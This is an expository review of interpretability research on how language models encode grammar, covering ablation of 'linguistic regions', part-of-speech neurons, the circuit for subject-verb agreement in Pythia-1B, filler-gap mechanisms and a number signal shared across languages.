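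In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) suggest that the damage may have little to do with language. Some outlier coordinates have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and storing their values imprecisely can severely damage a model. They argue that a method based on differences in activation is likely to select these coordinates, and that setting them to zero would then harm every ability. The method would select an outlier whose activations differ consistently between sentences and made-up words, but size alone is not enough, because multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves t unchanged. One way to test this explanation is to repeat the removal while leaving the outliers in place, as a study of weights in LLaMA-2 did.

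### Removing 1% to 3% of the weights

Two papers from largely the same group at Fudan University looked for a "core linguistic region" among the weights of LLaMA-2, a model from Meta. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, trained the model further on six languages and chose the weights that changed least, reasoning that the basic rules of language should stay the same. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, chose the weights on which the model's predictions depended most. To estimate how much the prediction error would change if a weight θ became zero, they calculated

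|g θ|

where g is the gradient, the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes.

With either choice, damaging 3% of the weights made the model useless in all 30 test languages. Zhang and colleagues measured this with perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity on Spanish text rose from 17 to 51,941, whereas removing a random 3% of the weights raised it only to 19.

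These perplexities are too high for a loss of grammar alone to explain. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. A model that had lost its grammar but still gave common words higher probabilities would have a much lower perplexity. The selection method is also partly circular. Zhang and colleagues picked the weights whose removal should increase the error most, removed them and found that the error increased. The procedure doesn't separate grammar from anything else a model needs to predict text.

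Another of their experiments makes a general breakdown an even more likely explanation. Before each attention and feedforward layer, LLaMA-2 rescales the residual stream and multiplies every coordinate by a learned weight. When Zhao and colleagues reset one of these weights, for coordinate 2100 in the second layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, perplexity rose from 5.9 to 83,224. Resetting the weight of another coordinate in the same layer had no noticeable effect. Since a single weight can't contain the grammar of a language, perplexity probably rose because the wrong value disrupted the calculations that followed.

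Coordinate 2100 is one of two outliers in this model. To test whether the outliers explain the whole collapse, Zhang and colleagues removed the weight-matrix rows or columns that had the most "linguistic" weights, once with the outliers included and once with them excluded. The table gives the perplexity after they removed five of these rows or columns from each matrix. The intact model's perplexity was 5.9.

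| Where they removed weights | Outliers included | Outliers left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and feedforward layers | 41,841 | 591 |
| Feedforward layers only | 32,573 | 8.1 |
| Attention only, coordinates of the residual stream | 526 | 163 |
| Attention only, coordinates inside the heads | 33.5 | 29.8 |

The outliers account for nearly all the damage in the feedforward layers but not all of it in attention, which supports Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the other coordinates in the region matter too. This does not show that those coordinates store grammar, since removing any influential part of attention could have a similar effect.

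The best evidence against a store of grammar comes from a repair experiment in the same paper. The researchers set the top 1% of weights to zero, which raised the perplexity on English text from 14 to over 4 million, and then trained the model on Chinese. When the zeroed weights were free to change, 2,000 Chinese samples brought the English perplexity back to 14.4. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the region holds competence common to many languages. But a model can't learn English grammar and vocabulary from 2,000 samples of Chinese, so most of its English must have survived in the other 99% of the weights, and the zeroed 1% must have been needed to use it.

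Removing weights can have more specific effects. Zhang and colleagues also selected the top 1% of weights for Russian and excluded any that were also in the top or bottom 1% for the other five languages. Removing the weights that were left raised perplexity from 12.1 to 28.9 on Russian and from 9.4 to 18.1 on Ukrainian, but only from 8.6 to 8.9 on Chinese. This difference shows that the weights matter particularly for Russian and Ukrainian and that removing them did not cause a general breakdown, but the reason could be the languages' vocabulary or the Cyrillic alphabet as easily as their grammar.

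### Neurons for parts of speech

Another study removed individual neurons in feedforward layers. These neurons have their own weights, so they are easier to connect to a location than residual-stream coordinates. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B that help predict nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. They used incomplete sentences from the British National Corpus and kept only those where the original next word was the same part of speech as the first word of all ten continuations by another language model.

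For each incomplete sentence, the researchers estimated every neuron's contribution to the prediction by raising its activation from zero to its actual value in ten steps and adding up the effects. They kept the neurons that were often among the top contributors for at least one part of speech, then used a statistical test to discard those that contributed about equally to all four parts of speech. This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total, spread over all 32 layers.

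Disabling these neurons changed the part of speech of the predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average, against 3.6% for random neurons. Adjectives changed most often (59.2%) and nouns least (22.3%). But random neurons are a weak comparison, because Saki Norouzi and colleagues had chosen neurons that contribute strongly to predictions. Removing such neurons would probably change many predicted words even if the neurons had no role in grammar. Equally influential neurons with no preference for a part of speech would have been a better control. The researchers also disabled all the selected neurons together, so the experiment does not show that the "verb neurons" matter more for verbs than for nouns.

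They also trained a classifier to predict the next word's part of speech based on which of the selected neurons were top contributors. It was right 91% of the time with just 97 neurons in the last layer. However, these were contributions to the model's own prediction, so the classifier's input already depended on the answer.

### Separating grammar from knowledge and reasoning

If a model stores grammar separately, damaging that store should impair only grammar, and damage elsewhere should leave grammar intact. Neuroscientists call this two-way pattern a double dissociation. It is much stronger evidence of a separate store than a drop in one score, because general damage can't easily produce it.

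*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) provides the usual terms for this question. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, which in humans depends on the language network. Functional competence is the reasoning, world knowledge and other abilities people need to do things with language. Hanna and colleagues looked for a division between the two in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their formal tasks included subject-verb agreement and plurals of invented words ("one trult", "two trults"), and their functional tasks included naming the capital of a country.

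Removing a part can only show that it is necessary, and it can miss other parts that the task also needs. Hanna and colleagues therefore searched for circuits that were sufficient as well. They defined a circuit as a set of connections between attention heads and feedforward layers. To test a circuit for subject-verb agreement, they ran the model on a sentence opening like "The keys on the cabinet" but replaced the activations passing along connections outside the circuit with those for "The key on the cabinet". If the model still preferred plural verbs, the circuit was sufficient. For every task, they kept the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. The agreement circuit contained 0.71% of all connections on average.

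The circuits for formal tasks had little in common. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits shared by the number found in either, and the median was 0.15 for two formal tasks and 0.11 for a formal and a functional task. The division between formal and functional tasks was clearer when they used the circuit for one task to perform another. Formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and functional circuits did better on functional tasks. So these models have no single grammar circuit, but circuits for different grammatical tasks may work in similar ways.

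The strongest evidence that different abilities rely on largely different neurons comes from larger models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They estimated how much each feedforward neuron contributed to each task and selected the top 0.1% for each. On average, two tasks from the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons, while two from different areas shared 3.0%.

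To disable the neurons, Han and colleagues replaced their activations with those from a version of the problem that has a different answer, such as "86 + 16" for "86 + 15". They tested how disabling the neurons for one task affected the others:

| Neurons disabled | Drop on other tasks in the same area | Drop on tasks in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
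| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

This replacement has no effect on a neuron whose activation is the same in both versions, even if the task needs that neuron, so it could make the areas look more separate than they are. But setting the neurons to zero or to their average activation gave similar results. The models' mistakes also fit a double dissociation. They made errors of syntax and word form without the language neurons but still reasoned largely correctly, whereas without the physical reasoning neurons they came to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

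AlKhamissi and colleagues had found the opposite, that a model without its language units could do nothing. The results probably differ because the two studies removed different parts of the model. Han and colleagues disabled a share only one-tenth as large, made up of feedforward neurons chosen for particular grammatical contrasts, and the model could still read the question. However, five of their eight language tasks test agreement, the part of grammar where Kryvosheieva and colleagues found the most sharing. The result is therefore better evidence that agreement has its own neurons than that grammar as a whole does.

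## Tracing subject-verb agreement from the subject to the verb

Researchers have also traced agreement step by step through a model, from the subject noun to the verb form, mainly using activation patching between nearly identical sentences.

### Swapping one activation

A researcher can test one attention head with the openings "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They first run the model on the plural version and save the head's output at "cabinet". They then run the model on the singular version, replace the head's output at "cabinet" with the saved one, and let the later layers compute as usual. The table uses invented probabilities to show the arithmetic.

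| Run | "is" | "are" | log(P(is) / P(are)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject | 40% | 4% | 2.30 |
| Plural subject | 4% | 40% | −2.30 |
| Singular subject, head output from the plural run | 10% | 20% | −0.69 |

The patch moves the log ratio from 2.30 to −0.69, which is 65% of the way to its value for the plural subject. The researcher repeats this for many pairs of sentences and for every other head. Because the two sentences differ only in number, the patch leaves most of what the head carries unchanged. It is therefore less likely to disrupt the model as a whole, a problem that made several ablation experiments hard to interpret.

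This procedure measures a component's total effect, since all the later layers react to the change. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) explains that this total includes a direct effect and an indirect effect that passes through other components. Path patching, as described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), separates the two by letting the new activation reach only one chosen component. A researcher can also hold a later component at its original value and see how much of the effect disappears. For example, if patching a neuron at "key" moves the log ratio 30% of the way, but only 5% when a certain head keeps its original output, then most of the neuron's effect goes through that head.

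The effects of separate patches do not always add up. If two heads carry the same information, patching either one alone may change little. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examines such hidden interactions.

### From single units to sparse features

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied patching to agreement under the name of causal mediation analysis. The "mediator" is the component z that passes on the effect of a change in the input. They changed the subject's number and measured y, the probability of the originally wrong verb form divided by that of the originally right one:

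total effect = y(subject changed) / y(original) − 1

indirect effect of z = y(original, but z from the changed sentence) / y(original) − 1

When the verb came directly after the subject, the total effect in GPT-2 was between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on model size. With random weights, it was close to zero.

Finlayson and colleagues measured indirect effects by patching single neurons. When the verb directly followed the subject, the effects grew toward the last layer. When anything came between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the bottom and upper-middle layers and fell to zero at the top. The researchers take this as a sign of two agreement mechanisms.

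If the study patched the units at the subject, a simpler explanation is that the model predicts the verb directly from the subject's vector when the subject is the last word before the verb. Changing that vector can then affect the prediction up to the last layer. In other sentences, attention first has to carry the subject's number to the last word before the verb, and changing the subject's vector in layers after that is too late to affect the verb. The study could not show which heads carry the number, because patching attention heads gave no consistent results.

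Single units are also hard to interpret. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore patched the features of sparse autoencoders instead. An autoencoder of this kind rewrites an activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and its coefficient f is the strength of that feature in the current activation. The vector b is a constant. Training penalises both the error and the total strength of the features, so most coefficients are zero for any given token. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for every layer of Pythia-70M, with 64 times as many features as the activation has coordinates. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers published copies saved throughout training.

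Patching so many features one at a time would take too long. Attribution patching instead estimates each patch's effect by multiplying the change in the activation by the output's gradient. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that adds up gradients at ten points between the activation's original and patched values.

Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's preference for the right verb form, while about 1,500 units accounted for only half. This comparison makes the computation look more spread out across the model's own parts than it is. Arora and colleagues later found that circuits of neurons inside Llama 3.1 8B's feedforward layers were about 100 times smaller than circuits of units in those layers' outputs.

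Marks and colleagues also examined sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Some features detect the subject's number, and others detect the start of the clause. Attention then moves the number to the end of the clause, where further features favour the matching verb form. This description comes from a circuit with 86 parts that explains only 21% of the model's behaviour. The circuit's features are directions found by a second network, so they don't directly identify weights in the language model.

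### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced agreement through Pythia-1B's own neurons and attention heads. The model has 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15, each with 8 heads and 8,192 neurons. Their main test sentences begin with phrases like "The guard near the doctors". They used 400 sentence pairs to find components and another 192 to test them.

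They gave each component two scores. Necessity is the share of the log ratio that disappears when they set the component's activation to its average. Sufficiency is how far patching the component moves the log ratio toward its value for the other subject. In the invented example, the ratio moved 65% of the way. In the intact model, the log ratio averaged 3.48, so the right form was typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

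To find the head, Yao and colleagues tested every attention head at the last position before the verb. Head 7 in layer 13 scored 67% on necessity and 68% on sufficiency. No other head scored above 15% on both measures.

To find neurons, they multiplied each neuron's activation by a gradient, as in attribution patching. They computed the gradient on a simplified copy of the model that fixes each nonlinear step at its value for the current sentence. They then added a few neurons by hand, for a total of 21 candidates, and dropped the three whose removal mattered least. They acknowledge that they made several judgement calls and that the circuit may not be the smallest or best one.

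Ten of the remaining 18 neurons act at the subject in layers 1 to 12 and respond to plural nouns. One, in layer 5, had an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on other words. The model therefore seems to mark plural nouns and treat singular as the default. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) found a similar asymmetry with sparse features in Pythia-70M. Removing plural features from the subject made the model produce singular verbs, but removing the corresponding singular features had less effect.

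Head 7 then carries the subject's grammatical number to the last position. Its output there has 256 dimensions before the matrix O is applied, and Yao and colleagues searched for a single direction v that carries the number. They trained v so that swapping only the part of the output along v between two sentences would also swap their verb forms. On new sentences, v was 71% necessary and 71% sufficient, slightly more than the whole head. The other 255 dimensions had almost no effect.

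A trained search can find a direction that controls the output even if the model does not normally use it. That is unlikely here because the other dimensions had no effect, and other models provide similar evidence. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) found a single direction that controls agreement in the late layers of each of six models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5 32B. Reversing it after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes an attention head that writes the subject's number in a single direction, as part of a circuit that English and Spanish share.

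The last eight neurons act just before the verb, in layers 14 and 15. One is active after plural subjects and raises the scores of "are", "were" and "have", while two are active after singular subjects and favour singular forms. The other five push toward the wrong form. Setting all five to their average activations increased the log ratio by 24.7%. Yao and colleagues do not explain why the model has neurons that work against agreement.

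### How much the circuit explains

Yao and colleagues found the circuit with sentences that have a prepositional phrase after the subject, then tested it on other constructions and on 80 examples adapted from Wikipedia:

| Test | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "The guard near the doctors" | 78% | 83% |
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
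| "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

In the first test, patching the circuit made the verb form that agrees with the other subject about ten times as probable as the original form. For comparison, the researchers patched the head together with all the neurons in layers 1 to 12 at the subject and in layers 14 and 15 before the verb. This involved about 6,000 times as many neurons but raised necessity to only 83% and sufficiency to only 88%.

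The head is responsible for most of the circuit's score. When its output comes from the other sentence, the ten subject neurons can no longer affect the result through it, so the combined score can't show how much they contribute to the head. Path patching gives better evidence of this contribution, because many subject neurons had a smaller effect when the head kept its original input from the subject. The researchers also left the circuit unchanged and replaced the activations of the other neurons in these layers with those from sentences with the opposite number. The log ratio stayed at about 3.5, so those neurons seem to add little.

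Several parts of the model that matter for agreement lie outside the circuit. Replacing the layer 0 feedforward layer's output at the subject with its average made the model worse at predicting the verb, while doing the same in layer 5 had almost no effect. Yao and colleagues suggest that layer 0 may create the singular or plural signal that the circuit then passes on. Head 2 in layer 15 provides a weaker second route to the verb.

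Head 7 also gets some information about the subject's number from the preposition "near". Patching only what the head draws from the subject gave a sufficiency of 38%, and patching only what it draws from the preposition gave 18%. Some earlier part of the model must therefore have moved the subject's number to "near", much as attention does in the circuit that Marks and colleagues described.

### The weights behind the circuit

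The 18 neurons correspond to particular rows and columns of the feedforward matrices. Each neuron has 2,048 input weights and 2,048 output weights, so the 18 have about 74,000 in total. The four matrices of head 7 have about 2.1 million. Together, the neurons and the head contain roughly 0.2% of the model's weights.

Because the single direction v carries the subject's grammatical number, moving that information requires only one piece of the head's VO, the rank-one matrix V vᵀ v O. For a token with vector x, this piece computes the scalar x V vᵀ and writes the vector v O multiplied by that scalar. The experiments do not narrow down Q and K, which set the attention pattern, in the same way.

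These weights are also not enough to produce agreement on their own. The model still needs the final matrix and the earlier weights that distinguish "guards" from "guard". A small circuit can reproduce a behaviour and still mislead researchers about how the whole model produces it.

### How the circuit changed during training

Yao and colleagues repeated the analysis on copies saved during the training of Pythia-1B and of ten versions of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. Up to step 512 of 143,000, the models gave singular verbs higher probability whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 2,000, Pythia-1B chose the right form for both sentences in 99.0% of pairs, and the median for the smaller models was 96.9%. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 94.8% and 91.7%.

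The components behind this behaviour changed much more. For each head in Pythia-1B, the table gives the lower of its two scores. The last column is the estimated number of top-ranked subject neurons needed to reach 50% on both.

| Training step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 | Subject neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | at most 3.5% | 555 |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% | 42 |
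| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% | 21 |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% | 41 |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% | 31 |

The neurons were more stable than the heads. All 21 subject neurons at step 18,000 were already among the 42 at step 8,000. As head 7 in layer 13 took over, the effect of the neurons gradually shifted from the old route to the new one.

In eight of the ten smaller models, the number of subject neurons fell from between 345 and 766 at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58 at the end of training. The other two had sudden jumps in prediction error during training, after which almost none of their earlier subject neurons were still classified as subject neurons. The most important head changed in six of the ten models between step 2,000 and the end of training, and its final position ranged from layer 16 to layer 23, the last layer.

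A particular head therefore performs this function only in one model at one stage of training. The sequence of steps seems more stable. Yao and colleagues report that *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found something similar for several tasks, with the algorithm staying the same while the components carrying it out could change. It is unknown why the circuit moves and shrinks after the model has learned agreement.

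### Intervening nouns and unusual subjects

The fully trained Pythia-1B made its errors in sentences where the noun before the verb had the opposite number from the subject. This fits the course of learning that *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) reports for Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. The models first preferred the more frequent verb form, such as "is" over "are". They then became sensitive to the noun just before the verb, which made them worse at some sentences with a noun between the subject and the verb. They improved on all types of sentence only after that.

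The circuit does not explain how the model chooses the right noun. Yao and colleagues measured the plural neurons' activations on nouns preceded only by "The", so the neurons respond without a full sentence. They would presumably also respond to "doctors" in "The guard near the doctors". Head 7 must then take the number from "guard" rather than "doctors", and whether it does depends on its Q and K and on what earlier layers have written at the two nouns. The method used to find neurons kept attention patterns fixed, so it could not detect neurons that influence this choice. It is also unclear whether the errors arise because the head draws from the wrong noun or because another route interferes.

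The circuit's sufficiency fell from 83% to 42% when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Adding adjectives or an introductory phrase left it between 81% and 88%. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons before the verb may work only directly after a noun phrase. If so, other neurons, which the study does not identify, would have to determine the verb form after an adverb.

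The circuit did work with 13 new subjects (82% sufficient) and 36 new pairs of verb forms (85%). But the new subjects, like the original ones, were occupations or roles with regular plurals, such as "nurses", and each was a single token. The Wikipedia examples add nouns like "origins" but also leave out subjects that the model splits into several tokens. One example prompt in Solinsky and Pakhomov's study of Pythia-70M is "the men in the park", so there is some evidence about irregular plurals in a smaller model.

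A harder test would use subjects like "Anna and Tom", which takes a plural verb without containing a plural noun, or "sheep", which has the same form in the singular and plural. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) tests agreement with the invented nouns "wug" and "wugs", followed by nouns of the opposite number. Patching the circuit in such sentences could show whether the plural neurons respond to unfamiliar plurals or only to ones the model has learned.

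## Whether different constructions and languages use the same components

The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B covers one rule in one language. Linguists often explain several constructions with a single rule, and many languages have similar rules. A model could handle related cases with the same weights or learn each separately. To find out which, researchers look for the components that matter in one case and check whether they also matter in another.

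### Gaps and words like "any"

In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes several words earlier. Linguists call "who" the filler, the empty place after "liked" the gap, and the link between them a filler-gap dependency. Without a filler, an object has to follow the verb, as in "The man knows that the teacher liked her". A language model therefore needs information from "who" or "that" to predict whether a full stop or an object comes after "liked".

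Constructions that look quite different contain the same dependency. The filler is "who" in the question "Who did the girl choose?" and "the man" in "It was the man that the boss scared", which is called a cleft. Topicalisation moves the object to the front, as in "The author, the teacher liked."

Negative polarity items are words such as "any" and "ever" that need a suitable context. "No patient has ever complained" is grammatical, but "The patient has ever complained" is not. Other suitable contexts include questions, clauses with "if" or "only", and superlatives like "the fastest". One classic theory explains these contexts by the inferences they allow. "No patient ate fruit" implies "No patient ate apples", but "A patient ate fruit" does not imply "A patient ate apples". Questions don't fit this theory well, and later linguists have distinguished several kinds of context.

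Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, looked for model components shared across seven filler-gap constructions and eight contexts for polarity items. They applied activation patching to three Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models, ranging from 1 to 12 billion parameters. For comparison, they also patched sentences like "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", where the model has to carry information over a similar distance but recall a fact instead of applying a grammatical rule.

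They measured the effect of a patch with a log-odds score. Let A be the sentence with "who", B the sentence with "that", and y the full stop:

score = log [ P(y | A) / P(y | B) × P(y | B, patched from A) / P(y | A, patched from B) ]

Suppose the full stop has a probability of 40% in A and 4% in B, and patching a head changes these to 20% and 10%. The head's score is log(40/4 × 10/20) = log 5, or about 1.6. A head with no effect would score 0, and one that swapped the two probabilities would score log 100, or about 4.6.

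The usual version of this score compares two next words after the same sentence. That works poorly for polarity items, because "some" is often acceptable whether or not "any" is. Kumon and Yanaka therefore compared the probability of a single word across the two sentences in each pair. For the filler-gap pairs, both versions of the score give the same average.

### Three attention heads for seven constructions

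In Pythia-1B, the same three attention heads (heads 5 and 6 in layer 7 and head 2 in layer 9) stood out in all the filler-gap constructions. Patching showed a similar flow of information in each construction. Early feedforward layers process the filler, the three heads carry the result to the verb, and later feedforward layers turn it into a prediction. The sentences about capitals produced a different pattern. The three heads also had high scores in 20 embedded questions that Kumon and Yanaka took from ordinary English text.

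Head 7 in layer 13, which carries the subject's number in the same model, is not among them, so Pythia-1B seems to use largely separate routes for agreement and filler-gap dependencies. The larger Pythia models and both Gemma models also had heads that served all seven constructions, typically in earlier layers.

For polarity items, the important components varied from one context to another. Information from "no" reached the end of the sentence in earlier layers than information from other words, and the attention and feedforward layers that mattered most were different for "if" and for superlatives. This counts against the idea that the model checks one property of the context, such as the inferences it supports. But the contexts differ in wording as well as meaning, which could explain some of the variation. For example, "no" comes at the start of its sentences, while "wonder whether"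 is two words long and comes in the middle.

To check that the three heads affect grammar more generally, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied their outputs by up to 2 and tested the model on BLiMP. Accuracy rose or stayed the same on all the filler-gap tests, including types of gap they had not used to find the heads. It also rose on tests of polarity items, quantifiers and reflexive pronouns. On subject-verb agreement, accuracy rose only on sentences with another noun between the subject and the verb.

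So the heads help with more than gaps. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may track the hierarchical structure of sentences. This could help the model choose the right noun for agreement, a step that the known agreement circuit does not explain. Amplifying three other heads from the same layers would show how specific the gains are to these heads. In a similar experiment with a version of Gemma 3 1B, accuracy rose only from 52.3% to 54.9% on HANS, a harder task that tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another with similar words. Guessing would give 50%.

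The constructions reached their final state at different times in training. Embedded questions ("knows who the teacher liked") are about 15 times as common in one English corpus as pseudo-clefts ("Who the dancer is listening to is..."). The scores for embedded questions were close to their final level by step 4,000 of 143,000, while those for pseudo-clefts were still lower at step 10,000. Rare constructions seem to start relying on the same heads later.

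### Swapping one direction instead of a whole head

A head's output in Pythia-1B has 256 dimensions, so two constructions could use the same head to carry different information. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for something smaller, a single direction in an activation vector. Take "I know that the man liked" as the base sentence and "I know who the man liked" as the source. If their vectors at some layer and position are b and s, and a is a direction of length 1, DAS replaces b with

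b + (s · a − b · a) a

If s · a is 3 and b · a is −2, the researcher adds 5a to b, which changes b only along a. Training adjusts a, but not the model's weights, until the swap makes the model predict the source sentence's next word, here a full stop. Yao and colleagues used the same kind of search to find the direction that carries grammatical number in the agreement head.

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, trained such directions on the residual stream of three Pythia models. They trained each direction on one or six filler-gap constructions and tested it on the others. In one-clause sentences, the directions worked significantly better on new constructions than on either of two controls, at every position from the filler to the verb. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other had the same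 possible next words as the filler-gap sentences, but the choice between them depended on whether the verb takes an object ("ran" or "liked").

Directions transferred better when the training and test sentences both had people as fillers ("who") or both had things ("what"), even within one construction, though linguists do not usually treat this difference as part of the rule. In sentences with two clauses, like "I know who the man said that the boy liked", directions from one-clause sentences worked up to the first subject, lost most of their effect at the first verb, and regained some of it at the second. This may be because the model processes text left to right, and nothing before "said" indicates that another clause is coming.

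Boguraev and colleagues also found that directions trained on common constructions tended to transfer well to others, and that rare constructions tended to benefit from directions trained on other constructions. They propose that a model develops a robust mechanism for common constructions and reuses it for rare ones. Relative clauses and topicalisation were exceptions. Directions from relative clauses transferred poorly although the construction is very common, and topicalisation benefited little although it is rare. The researchers attribute these exceptions to differences in structure, but seven constructions are too few to separate the effects of frequency and similarity.

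A smaller model showed the opposite tendency. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) studied a network with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, trained on about 100 million words of text like that a child might encounter. Questions are common in such text, and topicalisation is very rare. The table gives the average log-odds score after 100 million words.

| Training sentences for the direction | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
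|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalisation | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Directions from the rare construction transferred better than those from the common one. This difference disappeared with longer training, so it may occur only early in training. In both models, the two constructions shared only part of a mechanism.

### Whether the learned directions overfit

A direction in Pythia-1B's residual stream has 2,048 numbers, and a typical training set for DAS has about 200 pairs of sentences. The search could therefore find a direction that fits those particular words rather than the grammatical rule. Kumon and Yanaka checked for this by training directions on some constructions and testing them on another, once with the words from training and once with entirely different words and a different sentence template. On the residual stream, the directions worked much less well with the new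 words and template, whereas ordinary patching gave similar results in both tests.

Kumon and Yanaka also found weaker effects with DAS than with patching when they applied it to the combined output of each attention layer, especially in the early and middle layers. A researcher relying on DAS would therefore have overestimated the role of the later layers. The two methods gave more similar results for individual heads.

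The claim that filler-gap constructions share components still holds despite this criticism, because patching, which requires no training, also supports it. The more detailed findings from DAS are less certain, because a direction that has overfitted to sentences with "who" will work less well on sentences with "what", even if the model processes both the same way. Overfitting could also create apparent differences between common and rare constructions. But patching a whole head can't show whether the constructions use the same direction within it. The best evidence for a shared direction would be one that works on new words as well as new constructions.

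### Questions that reach into coordinated phrases

Some positions don't easily allow gaps. "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong because the gap is in only one half of a phrase joined by "and". Linguists call such phrases islands. Yet most people accept "I know what she looked down and saw", which seems to have the same structure.

Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, compared 25 models of up to 9 billion parameters with existing acceptability ratings for 33 such phrases, each from about 20 people. They measured how strongly "what" makes a model expect a gap, compared with "that":

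strength = log [ P(gap | "what") / P(no gap | "what") ] − log [ P(gap | "that") / P(no gap | "that") ]

Here "gap" means a next word that leaves the object out, such as a full stop, and "no gap" means one that begins an object, such as "the". This strength correlated with the human ratings at between 0.54 and 0.80, depending on the model. The models had therefore learned the differences between individual phrases as well as the general restriction.

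Boguraev and Mahowald then trained DAS directions on ordinary questions without "and", like "I saw what she got", and applied them to the coordinated phrases in three small models. The more "what" raised a model's predicted probability of a gap in a phrase, the more effect the directions had there. They conclude that the models use the ordinary filler-gap mechanism in all these phrases and that islands block it to different degrees.

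The transfer itself is good evidence, but the correlation is partly built into the measures. In the usual log-odds score, a swap that completely exchanged the predictions for the "what" and "that" sentences would score exactly the strength defined above. A swap therefore has little to change in phrases where "what" makes little difference, whether or not something blocks the mechanism.

To look for the block itself, they trained directions that turn the predictions for an unacceptable phrase into those for an acceptable one. The directions also put phrases of intermediate acceptability roughly in order. Swapping had some effect from the first verb on, before the model reached the verb with the gap. A simple classifier given only the words before "and" also identified the acceptable phrases with 100% accuracy on 16 phrases, so the models may use cues from those words.

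Boguraev and Mahowald examined the direction at "and" in layer 6 of GPT-2. They passed 100,000 short extracts from old books through the model and noted which tokens had values similar to those in acceptable phrases and which had values similar to those in unacceptable ones. The "and" in "crept up and stolen" and "look up and see" fell in the first group, along with "to" when it expresses a purpose, while the "and" in "meat and bread" and "books and papers" fell in the second, along with "or" and "nor". Boguraev and Mahowald propose that the model represents "and" in two ways, one for connected events and one for plain lists. The linguist John Ross made a related suggestion in 1967, that "went to the store and bought" comes from "went to the store to buy".

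A simpler explanation is that the direction may separate the kinds of word GPT-2 predicts next, rather than two meanings of "and". GPT-2 processes "and" before it has the next word. After "baked cookies and", another noun is likely, while after "looked down and" a verb is more likely. Boguraev and Mahowald call the analysis qualitative and note that they can't rule out surface cues, such as whether the first verb has an object.

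### One number signal for English and Spanish

When two languages share a component, particular words are less likely to be the reason, because the languages' words are mostly different. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* gives the most detailed example. In Gemma 2B, patching pointed to the same attention head, head 7 in layer 13, for English and Spanish agreement. (The agreement head in Pythia-1B has the same number by coincidence.) Neuron 2069 in that layer's feedforward part reads the head's output. Gemma's neurons can have large negative values as well as positive ones. In both languages, a positive value of this neuron raises the scores of plural verbs, and a negative value raises those of singular verbs.

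The researchers then tested whether the two languages use the same direction. They found the main direction in which the head's output varied across English sentences and added it to the head's output in Spanish ones. This made the model give singular subjects plural Spanish verbs, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. The most likely words other than verbs hardly changed. Because the direction came from English sentences, it can't have overfitted to Spanish words.

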